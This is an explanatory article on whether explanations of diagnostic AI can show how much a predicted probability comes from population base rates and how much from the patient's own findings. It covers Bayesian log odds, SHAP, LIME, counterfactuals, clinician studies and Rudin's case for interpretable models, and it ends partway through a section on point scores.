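# Explaining medical AI: can a clinician tell whether a diagnosis rests on population statistics or on the patient?

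## What a diagnostic probability is made of

A diagnostic AI system takes information about a patient, such as a scan, blood results or answers to questions about symptoms, and returns the probability that the patient has a certain disease. That probability combines how common the disease is in the patient's population with what the history, examination and tests have found in this particular patient. Doctors combined the two by judgment long before such software existed, and statisticians have an exact rule for doing so. The software usually shows only the resulting probability. Research on explainable AI tries to determine what produced it. Whether that research succeeds matters first to the clinician who has to act on the probability, and later perhaps to a regulator or a court.

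### Bayes' rule in log odds

The *base rate*, or prior, is the share of a stated population that has the disease. It serves as a patient's probability of disease before anyone knows anything about the individual case. The population has to be stated because the rate depends on it. A disease that affects one in fifty people at a screening clinic may affect one in five patients whom family doctors refer to a specialist.

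The *likelihood ratio* of a finding is how many times more probable the finding is in people with the disease than in people without it. If a fever is twice as probable in a patient with flu as in a patient without, its likelihood ratio is 2. Alvarez-Melis, Kaur and colleagues (2021) use the example of flu and fever in *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability*, and point out that the ratio carries no information about the base rate of flu. For a yes-or-no test, the likelihood ratio of a positive result is the sensitivity (the share of people with the disease who test positive) divided by one minus the specificity (the share of people without it who test negative).

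Doctors and patients confuse the strength of a test with the probability of disease. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) repeats a well-known case. A mammogram with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity has a likelihood ratio of 8, which looks like strong evidence. But if only 1% of the women screened have breast cancer, only about 7% of those who test positive once have it. Some people, including physicians, mistakenly give the sensitivity as the probability of cancer, an error psychologists call *base rate neglect*.

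The 7% is calculated using odds rather than probabilities. The odds of an event with probability p are p / (1 − p), so a probability of 1% is odds of 1 to 99. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds before the finding by the finding's likelihood ratio, here 8, to give odds of 8 to 99. That is 8 cases in 107, or about 7%. The clinical primer *Likelihood ratios* teaches this as a bedside routine. The doctor estimates a pretest probability from history and examination, converts it to odds, multiplies by the likelihood ratio, and converts the result back to a probability.

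Taking natural logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. On the *log odds* scale, log(p / (1 − p)), the rule for a disease D and evidence e becomes

$$\log\frac{P(D\mid e)}{P(\text{not }D\mid e)}=\log\frac{P(D)}{P(\text{not }D)}+\log\frac{P(e\mid D)}{P(e\mid \text{not }D)}$$

or, in words, posterior log odds = prior log odds + weight of evidence. The *weight of evidence* is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. It is positive when the finding favors the disease, negative when it tells against it, and zero when the finding is equally common with and without the disease. (The name goes back to the logician Charles Sanders Peirce, according to a commentary on *Likelihood Ratio as Weight of Forensic Evidence*.) Zero on the log odds scale is a probability of 50%.

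The weights of several findings can be added together if the likelihood ratio for each further finding comes from patients who already have the earlier ones. People often forget this condition. Fever and chills tend to occur together, so a doctor who looks up each separately and adds both weights in full counts much of the same evidence twice.

It helps to keep the two terms separate because a doctor can use the same likelihood ratio in different clinics but has to look up the base rate each time. *Five Decades of Infusion Testing in Idiopathic Normal-Pressure Hydrocephalus*, a review of a neurological test, describes likelihood ratios as "largely independent of disease prevalence". The qualifier "largely" is fair, since a test that separates advanced disease from health may do worse on early disease.

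### Two patients at 71%

Patient A belongs to a group in which 20% have the disease, and has one finding with a likelihood ratio of 10. Patient B belongs to a group in which 2% have it, and has findings with a combined likelihood ratio of 122.5. For example, B might have the same finding as A plus a second one that multiplies the odds by a further 12.25.

| | Base rate | Prior log odds | Likelihood ratio | Weight of evidence | Posterior log odds | Probability |
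|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient A | 20% | −1.39 | 10 | +2.30 | +0.92 | 71% |
| Patient B | 2% | −3.89 | 122.5 | +4.81 | +0.92 | 71% |
| A's finding at B's base rate | 2% | −3.89 | 10 | +2.30 | −1.59 | 17% |

Both patients end at odds of 2.5 to 1, a probability of about 71%. Being in A's group rather than B's multiplies the odds by 12.25, and B's second finding multiplies B's odds by the same factor. If A were in B's group and had the same finding, A's probability would drop to 17%.

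A clinician who sees only "71%" cannot tell whether her patient is A or B, since every pair of prior and weight that adds up to 0.92 produces the same output. But the sensible next step differs. With A, she should ask whether the patient really belongs to the 20% group and whether 20% is still the right rate for it. With B, she should check that the findings are real, because the probability depends almost entirely on them.

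### Four things a prediction can rest on

So far we have counted two ingredients, population and patient. Counting four is more useful in working systems, because "population" covers two different things and hospital records contain a kind of data that is neither population nor patient.

The simplest component of a diagnostic probability is the overall base rate. Von Felten and colleagues describe a screening tool developed with data from a dengue outbreak, when dengue cases outnumber influenza and the common cold. In an ordinary season, the tool may overdiagnose dengue in patients who have a cold. A similar problem has developed more slowly in cardiology. For decades, doctors estimated the chance of obstructive coronary artery disease (narrowed heart arteries) from age, sex and the nature of the chest pain, using a model that Diamond and Forrester published in 1979. Gorog (2026), in *Great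 debate*, explains that the model now overestimates this chance because the disease has become less common among patients referred for chest pain.

*Group membership* is a feature, such as age band, sex, ancestry or hospital, that informs a prediction through the group's disease rate. Age and sex work this way in the coronary models. An older man starts from a higher probability than a younger woman, before either describes any pain, because older men have had coronary disease more often.

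A *clinical finding* is a symptom, sign, test result or image feature observed in this patient, such as pain that comes on with exertion, a change on the exercise ECG, or a shadow on a film. Cardiologists use "pre-test probability" to mean the probability before the next test. It already takes into account the nature of the pain, which is a finding, so it is not a base rate in the sense above.

Outsiders tend not to expect the *process variable*, an input that records what staff did or suspected. *Machine learning for patient risk stratification* (Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes the result of a blood test, which reflects the patient's body, from the decision to order it, which reflects what a clinician thinks if the order is not routine. Its example is the test for troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases. A model can learn that patients with a troponin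 order are more likely to be having a heart attack. This is true, but the doctor who placed the order has already thought of it.

Process variables, such as when a test was ordered, can carry a surprising amount of information. A white cell count ordered at three in the morning, for example, suggests that someone was worried about the patient. In *Biases in electronic health record data*, Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018) examined 272 common laboratory tests in 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals. For 233 of the tests, the presence of an order, regardless of the result, was associated with the odds of being alive three years later. For 118 of 174 tests, the timing of the orders (hour, weekday and frequency) predicted survival better than the results did.

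Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues then tested how well models could predict outcomes from such data alone. They trained neural networks on demographic details, admission data and first-day billing items from 42.9 million hospital admissions, without test results, vital signs or notes. For death in hospital, the network reached an AUROC of 0.89, compared with 0.95 for a published model that used the full record. (The AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the outcome gets a higher score than one without it; 0.5 is no better than chance.) The comparison is loose because the published model used data from two hospitals and theirs used data from 973. The outcomes were also death, readmission and length of stay rather than a diagnosis. Still, the result makes it hard to treat a high score on hospital records as proof that a model relies on anything measured in the patient.

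For sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, the answer depends heavily on the system. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (Yang, Jiao et al., 2026) cites an evaluation of an early version of the Epic Sepsis Model, a commercial warning program that many hospitals have installed. Its AUROC was 0.62 on predictions made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, but 0.47, no better than chance, when the evaluators excluded predictions made after the first sign that staff were planning treatment. Under a comparable restriction, an updated version's AUROC range across hospitals fell only slightly, from 0.82–0.92 to 0.80–0.90. Yang and colleagues warn against reading such a drop as the exact contribution of clinical judgment, because excluding later predictions also changes which patients are counted.

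A developer cannot always remove process variables by deleting the orders. A troponin value is a finding, but the presence of a value is a process variable, and both are in the same column. *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* acknowledges that doctors test sicker patients more often and test where they suspect something, and that the pattern of what they measured remains partly accessible to its model after a separate program has filled in the missing values.

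### Why a classifier's score absorbs the base rate

Most current diagnostic systems are trained classifiers. A classifier is a formula that turns one patient's inputs into a score between 0 and 1, using anywhere from a dozen to many millions of adjustable numbers. During training, an algorithm adjusts these numbers to reduce a penalty calculated on past cases with known diagnoses. The usual penalty is large when the formula gives the correct diagnosis a low score.

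The base rate enters the score through that penalty. If a fraction q of the training patients with identical inputs have the disease, and the formula gives each of them the score s, the average penalty is −q log s − (1 − q) log(1 − s), which is smallest when s = q. Training therefore favors a score equal to the share of these patients who had the disease. That share is a posterior probability, which incorporates the base rate of the training data.

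Suppose the training data hold 1,000 patients, of whom 200 have the disease, and that A's finding occurs in half of those with the disease and 5% of those without (a likelihood ratio of 10). Then 100 sick patients and 40 healthy ones have the finding, and training pushes the score toward 100 in 140, or 71%. If only 20 of the 1,000 are sick, 10 sick patients and 49 healthy ones have the finding, and training pushes the score toward 17%. Developers also often balance their data to include equal numbers of sick and healthy patients. The same finding would then score 91%, but that score would assume a base rate of 50%, which may not match any real clinic's.

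Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023), in *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*, measured the effect on 30 public medical image tasks, from chest X-rays to endoscopy. They trained a network for each task, then resampled held-out images so that the most common class was between one and ten times as frequent as the rarest. A score is calibrated if, of the patients who get 70%, about 70% have the disease. Neural networks are often poorly calibrated to begin with, and calibration generally got worse as the classes became less balanced than they were in development. A developer can correct for a new prevalence if there is a decent estimate of it and the disease looks the same in the new place, but few seem to have done so. Of 53 papers from 2020 to early 2023 that used the same data, one mentioned re-calibration.

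That count is three years old and covers image research, not products on the market. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026), on software for spotting early esophageal cancer, still lists changing prevalence among the problems that common development workflows don't handle well enough. However, it cites a 2020 reference for this claim.

### Counting the group twice

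Clinicians adjust a program's estimate for what else they know, and often they should. The 2024 guideline of the European Society of Cardiology recommends a coronary risk model that combines age, sex, symptoms and five risk factors, and it tells doctors to adjust the estimate for conditions the model does not reflect, such as severe kidney dysfunction. Gorog gives the case of a 53-year-old man with exertional chest pain who smokes, has diabetes and high blood pressure, and whose father had a heart attack at 49. The model's estimate for him is 17%. His exercise ECG is abnormal, which the model does not include, so the doctor may raise the figure, though critics complain that the guideline does not specify by how much. Raising it for the diabetes would be a mistake, because the 17% already includes it. The doctor can check this because the model's inputs are published. If a neural network reads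 a scan, she mostly cannot check what its estimate already includes, because the image may reveal the patient's age or the hospital even though nobody entered them.

Go back to patient A. The program shows 71%, and the group's rate of 20% is already part of it. The clinician knows that A comes from a high-risk group, assumes that the program worked from the general rate of 2%, and corrects for the difference. The odds of a 20% rate are 12.25 times those of a 2% rate, so she multiplies:

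$$2.5 \times 12.25 = 30.6 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \frac{30.6}{31.6} \approx 97\%$$

Her arithmetic is correct, but her reasoning would be right for a different program. In effect, she has credited A with B's second finding, which nobody observed in A. Raising the probability from 71% to 97% can also change treatment. If the disease were coronary, A's probability would now be above the 85% at which the European guideline recommends invasive angiography, a procedure that threads a catheter into the heart's arteries.

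A clinician can just as easily make the opposite mistake. A program that used the 2% rate would show 17% for A. A clinician who assumes this figure already accounts for the group would leave it unchanged, when it should be 71%.

Process variables can lead a clinician to count her own suspicion twice. She orders a test because she fears a serious condition, the order raises the model's score, and the higher score looks like a second opinion. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues point out that if the test comes back normal and she rules the condition out, the model may still show high risk because the test was ordered. She may then start looking for whatever she thinks the model has detected.

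### Post-hoc explanations and interpretable models

One way to let a clinician see what went into a score is to use an *interpretable model*, whose calculation a person can read and follow. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues call such models "glass-box" and list decision trees, simple point systems and additive models, which add up a separate term for each input. The coronary table is close to an interpretable model. Some systems are also designed to keep Bayes' two terms separate. LIRICAL, a program for rare genetic diseases described in *Leveraging clinical intuition to improve accuracy of phenotype-driven prioritization*, calculates a likelihood ratio for each abnormality a doctor has recorded before working out a post-test probability.

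A *post-hoc explanation* is an account of a model's prediction, produced afterward by a separate method, so the model itself can be completely opaque. The most common type is *feature attribution*, which assigns each input a share of one prediction. The best-known example is Shapley attribution, which uses a rule from game theory to divide the shares. For an image, the output is typically a colored overlay on the regions with the largest shares.

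An account of this sort may omit what separates A from B. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues observe that many explanation methods do not display the prior, and that those that do are still designed to explain the posterior probability, which already combines the prior with the evidence. Their own proposal displays the weight of evidence and lists the prior separately. Suppose the overlay for A highlights only the finding. It may correctly show that the finding raised the score, but the clinician still cannot tell from it that the same finding would have given a probability of 17% in another group.

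The two approaches also go wrong in different ways. With an interpretable model, the reader sees the calculation itself, so the explanation matches what the model did, but the calculation may be poor or its constant term may contain an outdated base rate. A post-hoc explanation can differ from what the model did. How closely the two agree is called *faithfulness*, and it has to be tested for each method because a clear and plausible explanation can be unfaithful. Some researchers conclude that only interpretable models should be used for high-stakes decisions. Complex black-box models are nonetheless very widely used, and post-hoc methods were developed to explain models that were already in use.

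## The case for explaining a finished prediction

In *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI*, Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2026) argue that a post-hoc explanation can be useful without reproducing what the model did. They accept that post-hoc methods only approximate a black-box model's reasoning, but say a clinician can still use the approximation to understand how the system behaves, make more accurate decisions with it, and justify those decisions.

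The best-known objection comes from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who argues that a completely faithful explanation would equal the original model and make the model unnecessary, so a post-hoc explanation must be wrong somewhere. Hatherley and colleagues reply that human experts' explanations often don't match the process that led to their judgments either, and other people rely on them anyway. They also cite the philosopher Andrés Páez, who points out that scientists learn from idealizations and simulations that are literally false. Rudin's argument is stronger against an explanation of a whole model than against an explanation of one prediction, because three numbers can reproduce Patient A's 71% exactly and still be no use for the next patient.

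### Understanding that is good enough to act on

Hatherley and colleagues have a functional kind of understanding in mind. Roughly, a doctor has it if she can predict how the system's output will change when its inputs change. They cite an experiment by Xinru Wang and Ming Yin in which post-hoc explanations made people better at such predictions. They argue that doctors who can do this are better placed to decide how much weight an output deserves and to explain their own reasoning to patients.

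The clinician who raised Patient A's figure from 71% to 97% would not have changed it if she had been able to predict that the same finding would score 17% in the 2% group. She doesn't need to know about the network's layers to make that prediction, but she does need an explanation that correctly describes how the output depends on the group. This requires less than copying the model's calculation, but it is still quite demanding.

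Hatherley and colleagues give an example of this difficulty in a footnote. A manager rejects a proposal and cites a lack of money, when he is really worried about his own role. The lack of money is real and a good reason for the rejection. But he would not change his mind if the money turned up, so nobody can use the stated reason to predict what he will do. Similarly, an explanation that credited A's score to the finding alone would give a good reason but lead the clinician to expect 71% in any group.

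For evidence on accuracy, Hatherley and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Julian Senoner and colleagues. Radiologists who saw heat maps along with an AI system's predictions were 4.7 percentage points more accurate at identifying lung lesions on chest X-rays than radiologists who saw only the predictions. Hatherley and colleagues acknowledge that explanations made the combined performance of people and AI worse in other experiments, and they call for research on when explanations help.

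Their claim about justification concerns the clinician's decision, not the model's output. An explanation gives the clinician evidence to cite, though it cannot prove that the output is correct. It becomes more meaningful, they suggest, when she also has what Mark Theunissen and Jacob Browning call institutional explanations, which cover who designed the system and what they did to avoid bias. Hatherley and colleagues would add information about the training data. That information is needed to separate the base rate from the findings, because a list of the features that influenced one patient's prediction will not show that the training data came from a dengue outbreak.

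In *Why we do need Explainable AI for Healthcare*, Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2022) examined seven criticisms of explainable AI and found none decisive. Some critics say that doctors can use opaque software if trials show it is effective, just as they prescribe drugs without knowing how they work. Cinà and colleagues think a better comparison is a radiography machine, which only specialists may operate because its users need to understand how it can fail.

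Their most useful distinction is between types of data. In a hospital record, an input such as body mass index or blood glucose has a clear meaning, so a clinician who learns that it raised a score can consider whether that makes sense for her patient. If it doesn't, she can report the problem, and several such reports may expose a fault in the whole system. Pixels have no such meaning, so when an overlay highlights a kidney, the clinician recognizes the organ but doesn't know whether the model responded to it or to something else in the same place.

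They have since become more cautious. In 2022 they described explainability as "our main tool against loss of control". In the journal version, *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (2025), they call it "a useful tool". They also claimed in 2022 that developers discard the vast majority of models before testing because explanation methods show them to be clinically implausible. They now write only that developers may do so.

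### What clinicians ask for

An anesthesiologist sees a 78% probability that her patient's blood pressure will fall after anesthesia begins. She cannot tell from the number what is raising the risk or what she might change. *Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models* uses this example to argue for explaining each prediction. An explanation might direct her to the patient's blood pressure before anesthesia, the planned dose of propofol or the drugs the patient already takes. The review treats such explanations as starting points for clinical reasoning, because researchers have not yet shown that acting on them improves outcomes.

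Clinicians seem to want this kind of explanation more than any other. *Improving Explainability and Integrability of Medical AI* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 22 studies of what health professionals want from AI systems. Twelve stressed explanations of individual outputs, and 11 stressed knowing which features contributed to an output and how much each mattered. Clinicians also asked how certain the result was and whether the system had seen similar patients. Some preferred to look into the reasons only when a result surprised them. Most of the studies were qualitative, and a few included developers or policy makers, so the counts don't measure how many clinicians hold each view.

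Two of the review's findings complicate the defenders' case. Clinicians' trust grew when the AI gave the most weight to features they considered important themselves, so an explanation may gain trust by matching what the reader already believes. They showed the least interest in the data behind the system, which only three studies mentioned, although a classifier takes its base rate from those data.

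### Shapley attribution for Patient A

Ranked lists of features most often come from *SHAP* (Shapley additive explanations), which Lundberg and Lee introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017). SHAP uses a rule that Lloyd Shapley worked out in 1953 for dividing a team's winnings among its players. It treats the model's inputs as the players and the model's output as the winnings. *Artificial intelligence and its clinical application in Anesthesiology* describes an early medical use, Prescience, a system by Lundberg and others that predicts low blood oxygen during surgery and gives the risk factors with each prediction.

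The calculation needs a value v(S) for every subset S of the inputs, meaning the model's output when only the inputs in S have this patient's values. The other inputs have to take some value too, and the simplest option is to borrow them from a reference patient. The software then adds the patient's inputs one at a time and records how much the output changes at each step. Since the change may depend on the order, it averages over all possible orders. For a set N of inputs, the share of input i is

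$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|N|-|S|-1)!}{|N|!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big]$$

The bracket is the change when i joins the inputs in S, and the fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. The starting point, with none of the patient's own values, is the *base value* φ₀ = v(∅). The base value plus all the contributions always equals the model's output:

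$$f(x)=\phi_0+\sum_{i}\phi_i$$

The model has two inputs for Patient A, the group and the finding. The reference is a single patient from the 2% group whose finding is uninformative, with a likelihood ratio of 1. The model then has four possible outputs.

| Inputs with Patient A's values | Log odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | −3.89 | 2% |
| Group only | −1.39 | 20% |
| Finding only | −1.59 | 17% |
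| Both | +0.92 | 71% |

Whether the group comes first or second, it adds 2.51 (the logarithm of 12.25, allowing for rounding). The finding adds 2.30 either way. So the explanation of A's score is

$$-3.89+2.51\ (\text{group})+2.30\ (\text{finding})=0.92$$

Compared with the same reference patient, B's group contributes nothing, because B is also in the 2% group. B's two findings contribute 2.30 and 2.51. This is the best case for post-hoc explanation. A and B both score 71%, but the clinician can now see that over half of A's rise from the reference comes from the group and all of B's comes from findings, so she has no reason to multiply A's odds by 12.25 for the group again.

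If the software works in probabilities, how much each input adds depends on the order in which they are added. If the group is added first, the probability rises from 2% to 20% and then to 71%, so the group adds 18 points and the finding 51. If the finding is added first, the probability rises from 2% to 17% and then to 71%, so the finding adds 15 points and the group 54. Averaged over both orders, the group adds about 36 points and the finding 33. The ranking here is the same on both scales, but with many inputs it may differ, as *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) illustrates.

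The averaging is needed because the effects of risk factors can overlap. *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension* (Rago, Palfi and colleagues, 2024) uses QCancer, a British tool for estimating cancer risk. The paper's fictional patient is a 65-year-old woman who smokes heavily and has indigestion and trouble swallowing. QCancer puts her risk of cancer of the esophagus or stomach at 31.9%. The reference is a healthy 40-year-old woman. Changing only the patient's age to 40 lowers the risk by 28.7 percentage points, and removing only the swallowing trouble lowers it by 30.8. These reductions add up to almost 60 points, more than the total risk, because each change also removes most of the other factor's effect. Shapley's rule divides the overlap so that the factors' shares add up to the difference between the patient's risk and the reference woman's.

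Lundberg and Lee prove that only this rule satisfies three conditions. The shares must add up to the output, an absent input must get nothing, and an input's share must not fall if the model changes so that the input contributes at least as much as before in every combination. But the proof applies only after someone has chosen how to fill in absent inputs. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, describe the main options: a single reference patient, an average over many reference patients regardless of the inputs already present, or an average over patients who share those inputs. The two averages agree only if the inputs are independent, which age and symptoms usually are not. A different reference patient could change A's +2.51 for the group to zero.

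### Why the base value is not the base rate

With the single reference patient, the base value was −3.89, which is also the log odds of the 2% base rate. The two matched only because the reference patient's finding was uninformative. SHAP software more often averages the model's output over many patients, and for many medical models it averages in log odds. The average of the log odds generally differs from the log odds of the average probability.

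Of the 1,000 training patients described earlier, 200 had the disease. The model gives the 140 patients with the finding a probability of 71%, or 0.92 in log odds, and the 860 without it about 12%, or −2.03. The average probability is 20%, which matches the base rate. But the average log odds are −1.62, which corresponds to about 17%. A clinician who converted the base value to a probability and took it for the base rate would be about three percentage points too low, even though the model is perfectly calibrated.

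The gap can be much larger. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) gives the example of two equally likely outputs with log odds of 0 and 4. The log odds average 2, which corresponds to a probability of 88%, but the two probabilities average 74%, which corresponds to log odds of 1.05. *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (2021) attributes the gap to the curve that converts log odds into probabilities, which flattens toward both ends.

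It is easy to make this mistake when reading medical papers. *Explainable Machine Learning Analysis of Perioperative Factors*, a study of agitation in children waking up after eye surgery, describes SHAP as showing each predictor's influence "relative to the baseline risk" and plots the contributions in log odds. A reader could reasonably assume that the baseline risk is the share of children who become agitated.

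The missing amount ends up in the contributions. *From Log-Odds to Shapley Values* (2026) derives this for naive Bayes, a simple classifier that adds up the weights of evidence as if the findings were independent among patients with the same diagnosis. In this classifier, a finding's Shapley value is its weight of evidence minus the average weight of that input across the data (with an extra multiplier if the classifier weights its inputs). Among the 1,000 patients, the average is −0.23 because most of them lack the finding and its absence counts against the disease. The finding's contribution is therefore 2.53 instead of 2.30, and the base value is −1.62 instead of −1.39.

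A developer can avoid this. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* gives conditions under which Shapley values divide up the weight of evidence. The model's probabilities have to be the true ones. The software has to average over patients who share the inputs already present, and average their probabilities before converting to log odds. For the 1,000 patients, this restores a base value of −1.39 and a contribution of 2.30.

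### LIME, heat maps and counterfactuals

*LIME* (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) fits a simple model to the black box in the neighborhood of one patient. It creates many altered versions of the patient's data by switching inputs on and off, runs the black box on each, and gives versions close to the original more weight. Then it looks for the simple model g that minimizes

$$L(f,g,\pi)+\Omega(g)$$

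where L is the weighted disagreement between g and the black box f, π holds the weights, and Ω is a penalty for complexity. The simple model is usually a weighted sum, and its weights are the explanation. Given A's four outputs in log odds and no complexity penalty, LIME would find the same 2.51 for the group and 2.30 for the finding. On a scan it switches off patches of the image by replacing each with an average of its surroundings. The clinician then sees which patches mattered, and group membership has no patch of its own. Lundberg and Lee show that one particular choice of weights makes LIME's result equal to the Shapley values, but LIME's usual weights are a rule of thumb and the contributions may not add up to the output.

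For images, the usual explanation is a heat map based on gradients. A gradient measures how much the output would change if a pixel became slightly brighter or darker. The software works backward through the network to calculate the gradient for each pixel, then colors the pixels with the largest values. Grad-CAM, a popular variant, uses coarser maps from the network's later layers and highlights whole regions. *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis* found that only 18.8% of studies offered any explanation, and most of those used visual methods such as Grad-CAM.

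A heat map of A's scan could help a radiologist check that the finding is real. But signs of age or sex may be spread across the whole image, and even if the map highlights some of them, it doesn't label them as such. The network may also store part of the base rate in a constant that doesn't correspond to any pixel.

*Counterfactual explanations* describe what would have to differ for the answer to change. The software searches for a small alteration to the patient's data that moves the output across a threshold, such as from above 50% to below it. For A, there are two alterations that need only one change. In the 2% group A's score would be 17%, and with an uninformative finding it would be 20%. A clinician who sees the first learns at once that the score depends on the group. If the software happens to show only the second, she will not find out. (Neither shows what would happen to A's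 disease. A counterfactual of this kind is about the model's output.)

A *rule-based explanation* lists conditions that are enough to keep the output on one side of the threshold whatever the other inputs are. The table shows what each method could offer for the two patients if the model takes the group and the findings as separate inputs or, for the heat map, gets both from a scan.

| Explanation | Patient A | Patient B |
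|---|---|---|
| Shapley attribution | Group +2.51, finding +2.30 | Group 0, findings +2.30 and +2.51 |
| Counterfactual for a score below 50% | 17% in the 2% group, or 20% without the finding | 20% without the first finding, or 17% without the second |
| Rule for a score above 50% | 20% group and the finding | Both findings, in either group |
| Heat map | Area of the finding | Areas of both findings |

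Every method except the heat map can distinguish A from B if it reports the model's behavior correctly, which often cannot be assumed. These methods also work only if the developer entered the group under its own name. With hospital records, the explanation would also list a process variable such as a troponin order separately, and a clinician who saw it there could recognize that it reflected her own suspicion.

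### What nurses and physicians said

In *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians* (2026), Brown, Oguss and colleagues asked 39 nurses and physicians at two American academic medical centers to compare three of these types of explanation. The explanations came from a working neural network that predicts whether a ward patient will die or need intensive care within 24 hours. Brown and colleagues had trained it on 284,302 hospital admissions, using 55 inputs such as age, vital signs and blood results.

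Each participant saw five synthetic patients, adapted from real patients whom the network placed at high risk. They first ranked the five features that they thought best indicated the risk. Then they saw an attribution, a counterfactual and a rule in random order, and could revise their ranking after each one. They also rated statements about each explanation from −2 (strong disagreement) to +2 (strong agreement).

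| Average for each type | Attribution | Counterfactual | Rule-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Increased my trust in the prediction" | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| "Increased my understanding of the model" | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| "I understood the explanation" | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Changes to the participant's ranking | 0.81 | 0.54 | 0.68 |
| Positive written comments | 15 of 24 | 4 of 23 | 5 of 25 |

Attribution came first on every measure, though all the average ratings fell between neutral and "agree somewhat". When participants rated the three types of explanation again at the end, the differences in trust and understanding were no longer statistically significant. Eighteen of the 39 participants wanted to see more than one type together. Physicians considered explanations more important after seeing them (1.89, up from 1.50), while the nurses' rating stayed at 1.0.

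The study, a preprint, is good evidence of what clinicians like. It cannot show that they judged patients better, because all five patients were at high risk and Brown and colleagues did not score anyone's judgment against an outcome. A participant who revised her ranking moved it closer to the explanation, which may or may not have improved it. Brown and colleagues caution that self-reported measures may not match objective ones.

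Shapley-style explanations help separate the role of population statistics from that of the patient's own data because their contributions, added to a baseline, equal the prediction. The attributions that clinicians preferred had also lost this property. Brown and colleagues used Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a straight path from a reference patient to the actual one, and whose contributions should also sum to the difference between the two outputs. For display, they rescaled the contributions to standard deviations and showed only five to seven features, so nobody could add them up to the patient's risk. Most participants would probably not have minded, since 30 of the 39 said they preferred to see just the top few features.

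Rago and colleagues tested whether 94 members of the public and 69 medical students understood explanations of QCancer scores. After each explanation, participants chose which of four descriptions correctly stated what a feature's percentage meant. When asked to pick out the most important feature on the charts, 86% of the students got at least three out of four right. But for SHAP, they chose the correct description about as often as if they had guessed. Rago and colleagues acknowledge that the task may have been too hard, although each description was only a sentence long.

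## The case for models that can be read directly

A clinician given a post-hoc explanation has to judge both whether the model is right and whether the explanation describes the model correctly. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that developers should avoid the second problem by building models whose own calculation is the explanation, at least where a wrong decision can do serious harm.

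She calls a model interpretable if its developer has constrained its form to suit the people who use it. The developer may allow only a few inputs, require their effects to be additive, or prevent the predicted risk from falling as some measurement rises. She gives no general definition because what people can follow differs from field to field.

### Rudin's argument

An explanation can reproduce a model's predictions and still name the wrong inputs. Rudin's example comes from American courts, where judges use a commercial score called COMPAS to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple model to the scores, included race among its inputs, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. But age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, so a simple model could predict the scores from race even if COMPAS never used it, which Rudin thinks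 entirely possible. In a hospital, the same kind of explanation might credit a patient's ancestry when the model had used a blood result that tends to differ between groups. (The objection is weaker against Shapley attribution, which changes the inputs of the original model instead of fitting a second one.)

Her point about information outside the model is relevant to Patient A. COMPAS does not account for the seriousness of the current crime, so judges have to combine that with the score themselves, and Rudin suspects that many don't know this. If the calculation were public, they could see what was missing. The clinician who multiplied A's odds by 12.25 made the opposite mistake, counting the group again when the score already included it. She too could have avoided it if she had been able to see the calculation.

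Short models also leave less room for typing errors. COMPAS needs more than 130 inputs. If staff mistype 1% of them, more than half of all forms contain at least one error.

Rudin calls it a myth that black boxes are more accurate on structured data, though many developers would say they are. Structured data has inputs that are meaningful in themselves, such as age or blood glucose. In 2018 she argued mainly from her work on healthcare, criminal justice, power grids and credit, where she had not found a high-stakes application that needed a complete black box. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (Rudin, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) gives a theoretical reason, based on the statistician Leo Breiman's observation that many different models often fit the same data about equally well. If outcomes are partly random, flexible models tend to fit the randomness and do worse on new cases,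 so the developer has to use simpler models. Many of these perform about equally well, and some are likely to be readable.

Their main example uses loan data rather than patient data. Seven types of model used 23 inputs to predict whether a borrower would default. Accuracy ranged from 69.7% for a random forest (a large collection of decision trees) to 73.8% for an interpretable additive model, with an eight-layer neural network at 72.2%. These differences are small compared with the variation between test samples, so the additive model did at least as well as the others but was not clearly better.

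The same experiment also showed that models can rely on the same input to very different degrees, which is a problem for anyone who wants to learn from a model what a disease depends on. When Rudin and colleagues scrambled one input, an outside estimate of credit risk, the prediction loss of one black box rose by 18% and that of the additive model by only 1%. Two equally accurate diagnostic models could likewise differ in whether A's 71% comes mostly from the group or from the finding. A clinician who reads a model learns what it does with its inputs, but not whether another equally good model would do the same.

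Rudin proposed in 2018 that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy a black box if an equally accurate interpretable model exists. Her weaker alternative would require organizations that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods were on the same task. She admits that interpretable models take more computing and more expert time to build, and that a company may find it hard to charge for a formula that fits on an index card.

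### Point scores and additive models

A *point score* gives each item a whole number of points, and a table converts the total into a risk. Doctors have devised hundreds of these scores by hand. Rudin shows one produced by a program called RiskSLIM. The score predicts whether a released prisoner will be arrested within three years, using five items about age and earlier arrests, each worth plus or minus one point.

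| Total points | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 11.9% | 26.9% | 50.0% | 73.1% | 88.1% | 95.3% |
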